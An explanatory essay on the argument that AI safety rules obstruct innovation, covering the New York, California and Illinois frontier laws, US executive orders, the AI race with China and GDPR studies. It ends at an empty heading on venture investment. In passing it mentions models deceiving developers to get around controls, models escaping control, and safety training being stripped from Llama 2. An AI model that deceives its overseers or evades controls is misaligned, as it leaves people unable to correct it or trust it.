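# AI safety requirements as barriers to innovation: the argument, the evidence, and the record of rules weakened or delayed

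## AI safety requirements and the claim that they obstruct innovation

An AI safety requirement is a duty to test, document, report on or restrict an AI system because of the harm it could do. Some come from law, and others are promises that companies have published. Most recent ones concern frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. They address severe harms, including help with biological or chemical weapons, large cyberattacks, and models that escape their developers' control. Companies and governments often object that safety requirements slow or prevent valuable AI development, so lawmakers should remove, reduce or delay them. This objection, the barrier argument, now appears in US government orders as well as in companies' submissions to the government.

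The first AI company to publish a policy on severe risks did so in September 2023, and sixteen companies agreed to do the same at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. In October 2023, a month after the first company policy, President Biden issued an executive order that imposed testing and reporting requirements on developers. President Trump revoked it in January 2025, according to the law firm Linklaters' account of both orders, *New U.S. AI Executive Order Favors Tech Innovation While Prioritizing Security*. California, New York and Illinois then passed their own laws. In June 2026, Trump signed an order inviting developers to show the government their most advanced models before release.

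### What developers have to do

Pre-release evaluation means testing a model for dangerous abilities or behaviour before users get it. For instance, a developer might measure whether the model helps someone with basic scientific training make a known pathogen. In the United States, companies largely choose their own tests. METR compared the policies of twelve companies in December 2025. Nine stated when or how often they would run evaluations, nine set conditions for halting a release, and eight set conditions for halting development. OpenAI's policy, for example, committed the company to hold back a model that reached a "High" capability threshold until safeguards had sufficiently reduced the risk. European law is more prescriptive, as the EU AI Act sets legal requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in employment, healthcare and education.

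A safety framework is the document in which a company explains how it will measure and limit severe risks from its models. Companies first wrote these frameworks voluntarily. California now requires them under a law known as SB 53, and New York and Illinois will require them from 1 January 2027. The final text of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), requires a large frontier developer to write, publish and comply with a framework, and sets a penalty for breaking the commitments currently in it. But the company chooses its own danger thresholds and safeguards, and it may rewrite the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within thirty days.

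Trump's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), asks officials to design a voluntary framework through which developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance. In practice, the line between voluntary and mandatory is less firm. The law firm Ropes & Gray, in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), called the scheme voluntary in form but pointed to the government apparatus behind it, including classified benchmarks that the National Security Agency administers.

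All three states' laws require incident reporting. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, notes that New York gives a frontier developer 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, while California allows fifteen days. Both states shorten the limit to 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

Only Illinois requires an audit. From January 2028, a large frontier developer there must hire an independent auditor every year, according to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the law's section on frameworks. In practice, this means checking the company against standards it wrote itself, as the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights stresses in *Show Your Work* (2026). The company may redact trade secrets and security details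 before it sends the report to the state, and DLA Piper found no provision giving officials an explicit right to the full version.

The new state laws add little liability, meaning the duty to pay people whom a system harms, compared with the other requirements. New York's RAISE Act leaves existing remedies in place but creates no private right to sue. A hospital that lost its records to an AI-driven attack could try an ordinary lawsuit, but it could not sue the developer for breaching the act. Only the state can act on a breach, and the fine goes to the state. The developer can also still argue that somebody else was responsible.

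### The barrier argument, and the claims inside it

The simplest argument against AI safety requirements is that testing, paperwork and audits take time and money that companies could spend on building. The public therefore gets fewer useful AI systems, or gets them later, so the requirements should be dropped. Critics commonly add that small companies cannot meet the requirements as easily as large ones, and that a country with strict rules will fall behind a country without them. *AI Governance Needs ISO-like Interoperability Protocols, Not Just Laws* (2026) briefly lists such concerns. In Washington, much of the concern about falling behind comes from the rivalry with China. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025), which is hostile to this reasoning, quotes Vice President Vance telling the 2025 AI summit in Paris that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative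 industry".

Executive Order 14409 says America leads in AI partly because "we refuse to stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". That phrase contains three claims. "Burdensome" means that rules take money or effort to follow, "stifle" means that they reduce innovation, and "overly" means that the burden outweighs the benefits. People who argue about AI rules often switch between these claims, though each needs a different kind of evidence.

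Rules nearly always cost something to follow, and a company's accounts can show roughly how much. The money, staff time and delay that a firm bears to meet a rule are usually called compliance costs. New York, for example, will charge large frontier developers for the running costs of the office that supervises them, in addition to what the companies spend on writing their reports.

A safety rule that costs a company money does not necessarily reduce innovation. The company may pay out of profit, or may already be doing the required work. The New York legislature stated in its findings that the major developers had voluntarily adopted published frameworks as best practice before the law required them. To show a reduction, a researcher has to compare what developers built under the rule with what they would have built without it, which no one can observe. The size of any loss also matters,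 since releasing a model three weeks late is a smaller loss than never releasing it.

It is harder still to judge whether the rule's benefits outweigh its drawbacks, because the benefits include the harm it prevents. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues, 2025) recounts how the United States made rigorous clinical trials compulsory after the drug thalidomide caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 babies. One can accept that trials are expensive and delay new drugs, and still want them. Conversely, a reporting duty might slow nobody down and still be a waste if no official reads the reports.

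In *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026) reserve the term "regulatory failure" for intervention that misses its stated objectives or does net social harm. By that standard, a rule can be costly and even slow some development without having failed, and a rule that achieves nothing has failed even if it costs little.

### What counts as innovation

Economists who follow Joseph Schumpeter use "innovation" to mean the process by which new products and methods displace old ones. In arguments about AI rules, it usually means new models, new firms, investment, or adoption, which is the use of AI by people and businesses. A single rule can increase some of these and reduce others.

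New York's final law applies its full set of duties only to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A publishing duty might take such a company some days of work at each release, so it probably has a slight effect on new models. Start-ups below the threshold escape most of the duties, and the law may help them a little against established rivals, if it affects them at all. Without the threshold, a fixed cost that a large company would hardly notice could use up a small company's budget. The number of new firms could then fall even if the number of new models stayed the same, and the rule could end up protecting the incumbents it was meant to restrain.

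Regulatory uncertainty, or doubt about what the rules will be or how officials will apply them, strongly affects investment. Investors may prefer a strict but clear rule to a lenient one that might change next year. Carvão and colleagues note that regulation can provide the predictability that long-term investment needs. They also warn that firms may move to places with fewer rules, which would reduce investment in one country and increase it in another.

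Supporters of safety rules argue that the rules can increase adoption of AI. At the signing of the Illinois law in July 2026, state representative Daniel Didech compared AI with cars, electricity and air travel, and argued that government safeguards let ordinary people trust such technologies, the Daily Herald reported. OpenAI and Anthropic had both supported the bill. Didech cited precedent but no measurement of how much AI use increases after developers are audited. If he is right, a rule could delay a model's release and still increase the number of people who eventually use it.

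Eguiluz and colleagues define innovation as responsible innovation, meaning development that answers to democratic values and social needs, and they reject the notion of innovation without accountability. This is a respectable view of what societies should want, but it is a weak reply to the barrier argument, because under this definition a rule that stopped a useful but unaccountable product would cause no loss of innovation. The four narrower meanings are easier to apply because they refer to things that can be counted.

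### Telling whether a rule has become weaker

Politicians seldom say they are weakening a safety rule. They describe the change as streamlining, alignment or clarification, and sometimes that is accurate. Comparing the old and new texts is a more reliable way to tell, and five points matter: what the rule requires, which firms it covers, when it takes effect, what the penalty is and who enforces it. New York's RAISE Act is a good example because the legislature passed one version in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026 after negotiating changes with lawmakers. The earlier version is the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025).

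| | As passed, June 2025 | Final version, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | Written safety protocol; test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests; no release of a model that creates an unreasonable risk of critical harm; incident reports within 72 hours | Published framework and a report on each new model; regular summaries of risks from the company's internal use; incident reports within 72 hours; no ban on release |
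| Firms covered | Companies that had trained a frontier model and spent over $100 million on computing power for such training | Full duties above $500 million in annual revenue; lighter duties for smaller frontier developers |
| Start date | 90 days after becoming law | 1 January 2027 |
| Penalty | Up to $10 million, then up to $30 million for later violations | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
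| Enforcer | Attorney general, who could also seek court orders | Attorney general, plus a new state office with power to write further rules |

The largest change is in what the law requires of companies. Under the earlier text, the state could have gone to court over a release it thought too dangerous. The final text requires a company to disclose its assessment and keep to its own framework, but contains no general prohibition on releasing a risky model. The penalty fell by 90 per cent. For a company just over the revenue threshold, the maximum fine for a first violation is about 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue. The start date moved back by more than nine months, counting from Hochul's first signature in December 2025.

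Under the final RAISE Act, a company that spends heavily on training but earns little is no longer subject to the full duties, but the lighter duties now cover some developers that the earlier spending test would have missed. Enforcement is stronger in one respect, because the new office can add reporting requirements without going back to the legislature. In November 2026 the attorney general also announced a dedicated AI unit to enforce the act, and the new office opened registration (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). On balance the final act is clearly weaker than the first version, although its enforcer is stronger.

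Comparing the old and new versions of a rule shows the direction of the change, but not whether the old rule was worth keeping. Lawmakers who regulate a young technology have to act before its effects are clear, because by the time they are clear, the technology is hard to change. This is known as the Collingridge dilemma. Lawmakers will therefore make mistakes, and there must be a way to fix them. A change is a correction when its supporters can name a defect, such as a term nobody can apply or a deadline nobody can meet, and the change repairs only that defect. It is a weakening when it removes protection that the defect did not affect.

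An earlier version of California's SB 53 required annual audits but delayed their start until 2030. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) explained in its *SB 53* analysis that the young industry of AI auditors needed time to grow. Legislators later deleted the audit requirement altogether, which a temporary shortage of auditors hardly justifies. The committee listed the deletion among changes made "to address opposition concerns".

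New York's revision is harder to classify. The industry group Tech:NYC (2025) welcomed it, saying that alignment with California would give companies clearer expectations across state lines. The argument has some merit, since companies do work that protects nobody when two states define the same model differently. But New York kept its 72-hour deadline even though California's was fifteen days, so its lawmakers evidently felt free to differ when they wanted to.

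A single revision can correct one part of a definition and weaken another. Under the 2025 text, a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" could count as a safety incident if the event gave evidence of increased risk. That wording is loose enough to leave a company unsure what to report, and the final text replaces it with a narrower description of a model that deceives its developer to get around controls. The same revision weakened the rule on stolen models. The 2025 text required a report when a theft of model weights, the numbers that make a trained model work, showed an increased risk of critical harm. The final text counts a theft only if it results in death or bodily injury, which is too late for a report to be of much use as a warning.

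## The arguments that safety rules hold back AI, and the replies

Whether a revision repairs a rule or weakens it depends partly on whether the complaint behind it was sound. Critics of AI safety requirements make five main complaints: compliance takes money and staff away from research; it hurts small firms most; lawmakers write the rules before anyone knows what they should contain; too many governments write their own rules; and a country with strict rules will lose to its rivals, above all China.

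Vice President JD Vance made several of these complaints in a speech at the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, which followed a 2023 British summit on AI safety. He said "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety", a line that the free-market R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* quotes with approval. He foresaw a new industrial revolution but warned that it "will never come to pass if overregulation deters innovators", according to VOA's *The U.S. Will Continue To Be the 'Gold Standard' in AI*.

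The White House turned this view into policy in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. The plan calls AI too important to "smother in bureaucracy at this early stage", a phrase that the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, has quoted in support of light regulation. The White House told officials to find and revise federal rules that hinder AI, and to direct AI-related federal funding away from states whose AI rules they judged burdensome. It also asked the government to evaluate frontier models for national security risks, so it evidently did not regard all testing as red tape.

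### Compliance takes resources away from research

Safety rules make a developer spend money, and the time of people who understand its models well, on assessments, records and legal advice, which leaves less of both for research. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, made this argument in 2021 when it warned that the EU AI Act would add "overhead on all AI spending". Google told the US government in 2025 that policymakers had paid "disproportionate attention to the risks" and often ignored the costs of misguided regulation. Abiri quotes both statements to dispute them.

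Staff time is a real constraint, since an engineer who can test a model for dangerous behaviour can usually also improve it. But a company that skips a test keeps the savings, while others may bear most of the resulting harm. If its model helps someone shut down a hospital's computers, for example, most of the loss falls on the hospital and its patients. Economists call such a loss an externality. Moving money from research to testing can therefore be worthwhile even if the company would not have chosen to do so.

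Some of the required work is also useful to the developer. A test that catches a model deceiving its operators gives engineers a fault to fix, and good records can save time later. Abiri cites an IBM report that shared standards for recording where data came from cut by 58 per cent the time needed to clear outside data for use. IBM was reporting on its own programme, however, and keeping data records is much easier than testing for dangerous abilities.

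Testing can also help sales. Customers usually cannot tell a carefully tested model from a poorly tested one, so they have little reason to pay more for the careful one, and the most cautious will buy neither. A common standard that buyers trust would let a developer recover part of its testing costs. Eguiluz and colleagues make this case with aviation, where the odds of a fatal accident fell from 1 in 25,000 departures in 1959 to about 1 in 29 million in recent years, while regulators tightened the rules. Better engines and navigation must account for some of that improvement, so the rules' contribution cannot be determined from these figures. Aviation does show that an industry can grow very large under strict safety rules.

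The argument that safety rules hold back AI holds up best against requirements that produce little besides documents, and is weakest where a test could prevent a loss that the developer would not have to pay for.

### Fixed costs hurt small firms and protect large ones

Many compliance tasks cost about the same for a small firm as for a large one. If lawyers, records and audits cost $500,000 a year, a company with $500 million in revenue would spend 0.1 per cent of it on compliance, and a company with $5 million would spend 10 per cent. Some small firms will give up or never start, leaving large ones with less competition.

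Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute told Congress that "Little Tech" innovators "struggle with the confusing and costly compliance requirements" of European-style rules. The Washington Examiner's *The high price of regulating AI* credits the rise of the internet partly to a permissive policy that "lowered the fixed costs of entry". Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank, concluded in a September 2024 report on European competitiveness for the European Commission that the EU kept adding burdens that were especially costly for small and medium-sized companies. Abiri, who defends regulation, concedes that the Dodd-Frank Act, the American banking law passed after the 2008 financial crisis, burdened small banks disproportionately and led many to drop mortgage products.

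Lawmakers can answer this objection by exempting small firms, as New York does with its revenue threshold. The company with $5 million would escape nearly all of the duties there. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, also covered only the largest companies and a narrow class of advanced models, according to the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry. Large parts of the industry fought it anyway, and eight Democratic members of Congress warned of its effect on California's "innovation economy". Their concern may have been sincere. Small firms build products on large companies' models, so a rule can hurt them if it leads a large developer to raise its prices or withhold a model. But this claim of indirect harm is different from, and weaker than, the claim that start-ups cannot afford the paperwork.

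Exempting smaller firms from safety rules reduces safety. According to Abiri, the cost of training a model as good as GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, fell from $4.6 million to $450,000 in two years. If models with dangerous abilities become cheaper to train at anything like that rate, firms well below the revenue threshold will eventually have them.

A revenue threshold also doesn't help small firms when rules depend on how people use a system. The EU AI Act classes hiring software as high-risk even when a ten-person company sells it. The EU's answer is the regulatory sandbox, a supervised setting in which a firm can test its product before selling it. Eguiluz and colleagues explain that the authorities advise participants on compliance and do not fine them as long as they follow the agreed plan. A firm in a sandbox saves some legal fees but still has to do the compliance work.

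In a more suspicious version of the argument, large companies want regulation because it hurts their rivals. Vance suggested in Paris that when a big incumbent asks for safety rules, officials should ask whether the public or the incumbent would benefit. In *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, Baird (2026) instead took the frontier developers' calls for a slowdown and government regulation as a sign of real danger, because industries do not usually lobby for their own regulation. The text of a proposed rule helps to decide between these readings. A licence that every newcomer must obtain can shut out rivals, but a duty that falls only on the companies asking for it is much harder to explain as an attack on small competitors.

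### Rules written early fix the wrong requirements

AI changes within months, while a law can take years to pass and just as long to amend. Researchers also do not yet know which tests reliably predict harm. A legislature that acts now will probably require the wrong things, and companies will be stuck with them. *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono 2026), published by the Cato Institute after the November elections, favours "light-touch regulation that addresses core concerns without sacrificing AI innovation". Elsewhere Londono warns that rigid rules could "smother a fast-moving technology" before anyone knows how much good it can do.

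The EU AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than a set amount of computing power, and Draghi pointed out in his report that some leading models had already passed that threshold. Lawmakers used computing power as a stand-in for danger because they could measure it. But developers keep learning to do more with less computing power, so after a few years a fixed threshold may miss a dangerous new model and still catch an old one known to be harmless.

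Weak certification tests are just as serious a problem. *AI Governance Needs ISO-like Interoperability Protocols, Not Just Laws* points out that a model can behave differently when given prompts that nobody tried during certification. A certificate is therefore a less reliable guide to how a model will behave next year than to how a bridge bolt will. Tech Policy Press' *Following Trump Executive Order on AI, Congress Must Act* goes further, arguing that letting developers experiment freely is probably the best way to discover both the benefits and the risks. If so, an early rule could slow safety research.

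The main reply is that lawmakers who wait for certainty may act too late, a problem known as the Collingridge dilemma. Eguiluz and colleagues add that David Collingridge, who described the dilemma, thought it could be overcome. He recommended rules that adapt as evidence arrives. Such rules can put the duty in the law and the method in a technical standard that experts can revise. Europe's data protection law worked partly like this, according to *AI Governance Needs ISO-like Interoperability Protocols*. The law stated what companies had to achieve, and an existing information-security standard, ISO 27001, gave them a practical way to achieve much of it.

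The American state laws are more flexible still, because they let each developer choose its own tests. This avoids writing the wrong test into law, but it largely leaves the company to decide what counts as passing. Lawmakers have to choose between a precise rule that goes out of date and a flexible one that is easy to satisfy. Critics who complain of both rigidity and vagueness are sometimes asking for no rule.

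Immature science does not favour leaving developers alone either, because a model cannot be shown to be safe if nobody can tell whether it is dangerous. Molecular biologists faced this problem in 1975, when they had learned to combine DNA from different organisms but could not say how risky it was. Abiri recounts how they paused some of the work, met at Asilomar in California, and agreed to continue under strict containment matched to the estimated risk. Official US guidelines followed in 1976, and research flourished. The comparison has limits, since the biologists worked in a small number of laboratories and had no products on sale, but it shows that a field can adopt cautious rules before it understands its risks and still continue the research.

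The strength of the argument for waiting for better evidence before regulating AI depends on whether a mistake can be undone. Lawmakers can repeal a bad reporting duty, and New York rewrote its RAISE Act before the first version took effect. But a developer that publishes a model's weights cannot get them back, because anyone may have copied them. Waiting does little harm for a tool that sorts customer emails, but it is a poor policy for a model that might help someone make a pathogen.

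### Differing laws multiply the burden

A model offered online reaches customers in every state, so its developer has to obey every state's law. If each state defines risks and sets deadlines in its own way, the developer must repeat the same work or follow the strictest law everywhere. If it follows the strictest law, one state's legislature in effect sets AI rules for the whole country. People who make this argument usually want preemption, a federal law that overrides state laws on the same matter.

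*The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (Londono, 2026) calls a regulatory patchwork "costly, confusing, and self-defeating", and the Washington Examiner essay describes fragmentation as "a tax on experimentation". Defenders of state laws also have to answer criticism from Jared Polis, the Democratic governor of Colorado. In testimony for the hearing *AI at a Crossroads*, Thierer quoted Polis's warning that laws like Colorado's would "create a complex compliance regime for all developers and deployers of AI", and Polis wanted Congress to override them.

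Rules also differ between countries. *AI Governance Needs ISO-like Interoperability Protocols* describes how one system can count as low risk in one jurisdiction and high risk in another, so its developer pays for two assessments. This hurts small companies most. Draghi counted about 100 EU laws aimed at technology and more than 270 regulators active in digital networks across the member states, so a company can face many authorities even in a union with common laws.

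However, different rules do not always multiply the work. A company that reports a critical incident to both New York and California within New York's shorter deadline satisfies both states, and the second report takes little extra work. The work multiplies when definitions conflict and one document cannot satisfy both states. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a foreign-policy think tank, found that the states' proposals for AI developers largely concerned transparency and contained few substantive requirements. Colorado was the exception, and its leaders were already considering revisions. The frontier laws passed in California, New York and Illinois also consist mostly of disclosure requirements, though Illinois requires audits as well. Publishing much the same safety framework in three states takes some extra work, but not nearly three times the work of writing it.

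Supporters of state laws also object to comparing them with a single national rulebook, because none exists. The New York State Senate's *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn’t Cut States off at the Knees* calls this a "false choice" and describes the real alternative as "essentially zero enduring federal AI law". Removing fifty different state rules without writing a federal one would reduce the burden of compliance, as repealing any law would.

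The argument against a patchwork of state laws is a case for uniform rules, which could be strict. In *Voters Want Congress to Act on AI. Here’s the Mistake to Avoid*, Arnold and Amdur (2026) agree that Congress should take the lead because AI is central to national security and foreign relations, and they want it to act decisively. The Carnegie Endowment likewise found that the case for federal regulation is strongest for model development, which is a national industry, although it thought universal preemption was probably unnecessary. Someone who sincerely objects to the patchwork should be willing to accept a demanding federal law in its place.

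### A country that regulates loses to its rivals

Vance told the Paris summit that the United States "is the leader in AI, and our administration plans to keep it that way", according to Boston Global Forum's *Four Pillars Roundup*. Senator Ted Cruz said in 2025 that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, also invoked China, writing in *Congress Shouldn't Stop AI Innovation* that "Slowing innovation will ensure that China writes the rules for the next century."

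Set out in full, the argument has three premises:

1. A country that gets ahead in AI can turn its lead into a lasting advantage.
2. Safety requirements slow its developers enough to affect who leads.
3. Getting there first makes the country safer, even after counting the dangers of building fast with few safeguards.

The conclusion is that the country should remove or postpone its safety requirements until its lead is secure. Abiri calls this policy the "Regulation Sacrifice" and tries to refute all three premises, though refuting one would be enough because the conclusion depends on all of them.

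The fear behind the argument has some logic. In 2020, the computer scientist The Anh Han and colleagues built a simplified model of an AI race, which Abiri cites. In the model, developers who take precautions spend more and move more slowly than those who skip them. Under these assumptions, a developer who skips precautions always finishes first unless an accident or a penalty prevents it. The dispute is over how well these assumptions describe the United States and China.

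#### How long a lead lasts

People who expect a lasting lead point to the cost of entry, which OpenAI's analysis suggested could reach $100 billion for a single very large data centre. They also expect American export controls to keep the best chips out of China, and customers to stay with the models they have built into their daily work.

Abiri replies with measurements of how quickly China caught up. On Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models' answers, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3 per cent in January 2024 to 1.7 per cent in February 2025. On MATH, a set of mathematics problems, the gap fell from 24.3 percentage points to 1.6 during 2024. China narrowed these gaps even though the United States had about ten times as much AI computing capacity and its AI companies attracted $109 billion of private investment in 2024, against $9.3 billion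 in China. In Abiri's account, developers publish many of their models, researchers take their know-how to new employers, and each advance soon becomes cheaper to copy. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek matched OpenAI's o1 model with a training run that cost about $6 million, though the model's full development probably cost far more.

These figures overstate the case somewhat. The gap between two models on a fixed test necessarily shrinks once both answer nearly every question correctly, and public comparisons leave out unreleased models. In late 2026 the best openly available Chinese models were still some months behind the leading American ones, so America has kept a short lead, which its companies must win again with each generation of models.

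A short lead can still matter. Suppose an American model could find flaws in power station software six months before any Chinese model could. Engineers might use those months to fix the flaws in American power stations before anyone could exploit them. Abiri concedes that the sacrifice could be rational if a year's superiority were enough to secure critical infrastructure or achieve a breakthrough in defence. But the engineers benefit only if they get the model before the attackers do. That requires a safety measure, namely a controlled release such as the early government access that Executive Order 14409 invites developers to provide.

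The argument that a lead in AI could grow by itself is harder for Abiri to answer. If AI systems can improve AI systems, a country that is slightly ahead may pull further ahead each month. Abiri attributes this argument to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and replies that early rules on chemical weapons and biotechnology gave the countries that followed them lasting advantages. The reply is weak because chemical weapons cannot design better chemical weapons, whereas AI systems might design better AI systems. As AI takes over more of AI research, the possibility of a self-reinforcing lead deserves more attention than Abiri gives it.

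#### Whether safety rules would change who leads

Protecting a valuable lead is a reason to drop a rule only if the rule endangers that lead. A leader six months ahead would still be more than five months ahead if a testing requirement added three weeks to each release. The delays don't accumulate if the company trains its next model while testing the current one. A rule would erase the lead only if it delayed releases by longer than the lead itself, or slowed training as well. Short leads also make falling behind less serious. If China could nearly close a large gap in little more than a year, the United States could presumably do so too.

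Abiri argues that good regulation often speeds up innovation, because companies can plan around fixed procedures and deadlines. He follows the legal scholar Anu Bradford, who blames Europe's technology gap mostly on shallow capital markets, harsh bankruptcy rules, restrictive immigration policy and inflexible labour markets. Draghi blames regulation more than Bradford does, but he also wrote at length about low investment and fragmented markets. Abiri also cites a game-theoretic model by Keith Chan and colleagues in which minimal regulation is never best for consumers, and strict regulation becomes best when foreign competition is intense. That result is about consumer welfare, not a strategic lead, so it hardly settles the argument about China.

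Abiri admits that badly designed rules slow companies down. The second premise, that safety rules slow companies down, may therefore be true of some rules and false of others, and a general appeal to the AI race doesn't show whether it is true of a particular rule.

#### Why deregulation might leave every country less safe

The title of Abiri's article, *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, plays on "mutually assured destruction", the Cold War doctrine that neither side could survive a nuclear war. Abiri argues that if one country drops its safeguards and builds a more powerful model sooner, its lead will last only months, because others will steal, copy or reproduce the model. Criminals may get it too. The country's rival, seeing it race, will drop its own safeguards in response. The dangerous models will remain, and neither country will have the rules that would have made them safer.

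Abiri groups the dangers into three periods. The most immediate danger is deception. A fake picture of an explosion near the Pentagon briefly pushed down share prices in May 2023, and Abiri argues that the main defences, such as labels showing where an image came from and liability for platforms, must be backed by law. Within a few years, models might help people make biological weapons, and governments would want to screen models before release. In the longer term, companies might build systems that they cannot control. Haste is most dangerous in this last period because such a system might be impossible to recall.

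Supporters of the race reply that if somebody is going to build such systems, a democracy should do it first and give them democratic values. Abiri doubts that the values would last. An authoritarian government would not have to build its own model if it could steal an American one and alter it, and researchers have cheaply removed the safety training from Llama 2, a model published by Meta. Abiri's argument is stronger here, at least for models whose weights an adversary can obtain. Anyone who relies on American models to carry American values should therefore want strict security for the models' weights, which is itself a safety requirement.

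Abiri makes two claims that call for different policies. The first is that deregulation harms the country that does it, even if its rivals keep their rules. A country that believes this should regulate even if no other country does. The second is that deregulation is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country gains by dropping its rules whatever the others do, but all end up worse off than if they had all kept them. Countries would then need an agreement to keep their rules, because any country that kept them alone would be at a disadvantage.

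Abiri mostly defends the first claim, and says that the Regulation Sacrifice "fails on its own terms". The claim is convincing for harms that stay within one country, such as fraud against its own citizens. A pathogen is different, because it could reach the United States whichever country's model helped design it. Liccardo's reply, that no amount of regulation will stop AI development, is partly persuasive here, and Abiri agrees that rules in one country are unlikely to be enough. But rules in the leading country cover the most capable models, including the ones most worth stealing. They would reduce the danger even without a treaty, though less than a treaty would.

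The competitors may also have partly created the race themselves. Boine, in *How Narratives Are Shaping AI Law and Policy*, traces the story of a race to May 2017, when AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat the world's top Go player at a match in China. Two months later China published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. American commentators compared the defeat to Sputnik, the Soviet satellite that had shocked the United States into the space race, and read the plan as the start of a new cold war. Yet the plan never mentioned the United States, and Canada had published a national AI strategy first. Boine argues that American attempts to contain China then probably encouraged it to race. This account does not show that the rivalry is imaginary, since a plan to lead the world is competitive even if it names no rival. But it suggests that one side's precautions can look like aggression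 to the other, and that announcing a race does harm of its own.

#### What China requires of its own developers

Many versions of the race argument assume that China does not restrict its AI developers. In January 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, wrote that Biden's executive order had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same", and that China obviously would not.

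China already had binding rules. Its Interim Measures for generative AI, which cover services offered to the public, took effect in August 2023. They require developers to file details of their algorithms with the authorities, undergo security assessments and respect "core socialist values". According to research that Abiri cites, Baidu, one of China's largest technology companies, had to hold back its chatbot ERNIE Bot for roughly six months while regulators completed the assessment. No American law imposed a comparable wait at the time.

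China's approval process became faster with practice. Eleven companies had approval by early September 2023, and 346 services had registered by March 2025. Abiri reports that most leading Chinese models cleared the process within weeks once the paperwork had become standard. China narrowed the United States' lead in AI during this period, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that any compulsory check before release makes a country lose the race.

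China's AI assessments give supporters of safety rules only limited help, because they were designed largely to control political content. A chatbot can pass by avoiding forbidden subjects and still help somebody make a weapon, so the assessments are not evidence that China would match an American requirement to test for such dangers.

China has also relaxed rules for the sake of competition. An earlier draft of the measures would have required a licence for every service and held developers to an accuracy standard that Abiri calls unrealistic. The government removed both requirements, and Reuters reported that it wanted to support the industry. The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang argues that China's lenient approach may give its companies a short-term advantage over American and European ones. The Chinese government appears to worry about falling behind, as the American government does,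 but it has kept the checks it considers essential.

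## What studies find about regulation and innovation

China's developers gained on American ones while passing compulsory checks, but one country's record cannot show how they would have done without the checks. Economists get closer to an answer by comparing firms that a rule affects strongly with those it affects weakly, before and after it starts. They have done this most often for the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which was adopted in April 2016 and enforced from May 2018. It covers any company in the world that targets people in the EU and handles their personal data. The company needs a legal basis, such as consent, to use the data, and must let people see, correct and delete it. The maximum fine is €20 million or 4 per cent of worldwide revenue, whichever is larger.

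### Profits and sales under the GDPR

Critics of regulation often quote figures from *Privacy Regulation and Firm Performance*, a 2022 working paper by Chen, Frey and Presidente. The paper estimates that the GDPR cut exposed firms' profits by 8 per cent on average, and their sales by 2 per cent. Small technology companies lost almost twice as much profit as the average, while large ones such as Google and Facebook showed no significant loss.

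Their data covered nearly 700,000 patenting firms in 61 countries between 2011 and 2020. The researchers could not see how much each firm sold to the EU, so they used the share of output that the firm's industry in its country had sold there in 2010. They then checked whether profits fell more after 2018 where that share was larger. A Swiss software company therefore counts as heavily exposed if Swiss software firms in general sell a lot to the EU, even if it has no EU customers itself.

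Two of the three authors, Frey and Presidente, published a revised version in a journal two years later, *Privacy regulation and firm performance* (2024), which no longer reports the 8 per cent loss. They counted only sales to European consumers, because the GDPR protects people and does not cover most trade between businesses. They also dropped EU firms from the main sample and adjusted for the state of the European economy, which could hurt exporters for reasons unrelated to privacy. Across all the remaining firms, about 277,000 in 31 countries, the effect on profits and sales was too small to distinguish from chance. The central estimate for profits was a fall of 1.2 per cent, but the margin of error runs from a loss of about 7 per cent to a gain of about 5 per cent, so a moderate loss remains possible.

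The effect was clearer among information and communication technology firms. Profits fell by 2.1 per cent at those most exposed to European consumers, while sales held steady, which suggests that the firms lost money on compliance but kept their customers. Their wage bills and non-recurring expenses rose, the latter consistent with a one-time replacement of computer systems. The loss first appeared in 2017, when firms were preparing for the GDPR, and was no longer statistically significant from 2019, though the data for that year are more limited. Frey and Presidente do not firmly claim that the GDPR caused the loss, since firms that sell to Europe may differ from others in ways they could not observe.

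Amazon still cites the older figures of 8 and 2 per cent in its policy material on the GDPR, and *Regulatory uncertainty is what actually holds back innovation*, a review for the Brookings Institution (Vinals Musquera and Brennen, 2026), repeats them. The published version is better evidence because it does more to rule out other causes. It supports a much more modest claim, that the law cost exposed technology firms about 2 per cent of their profits for a year or two.

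### Venture investment

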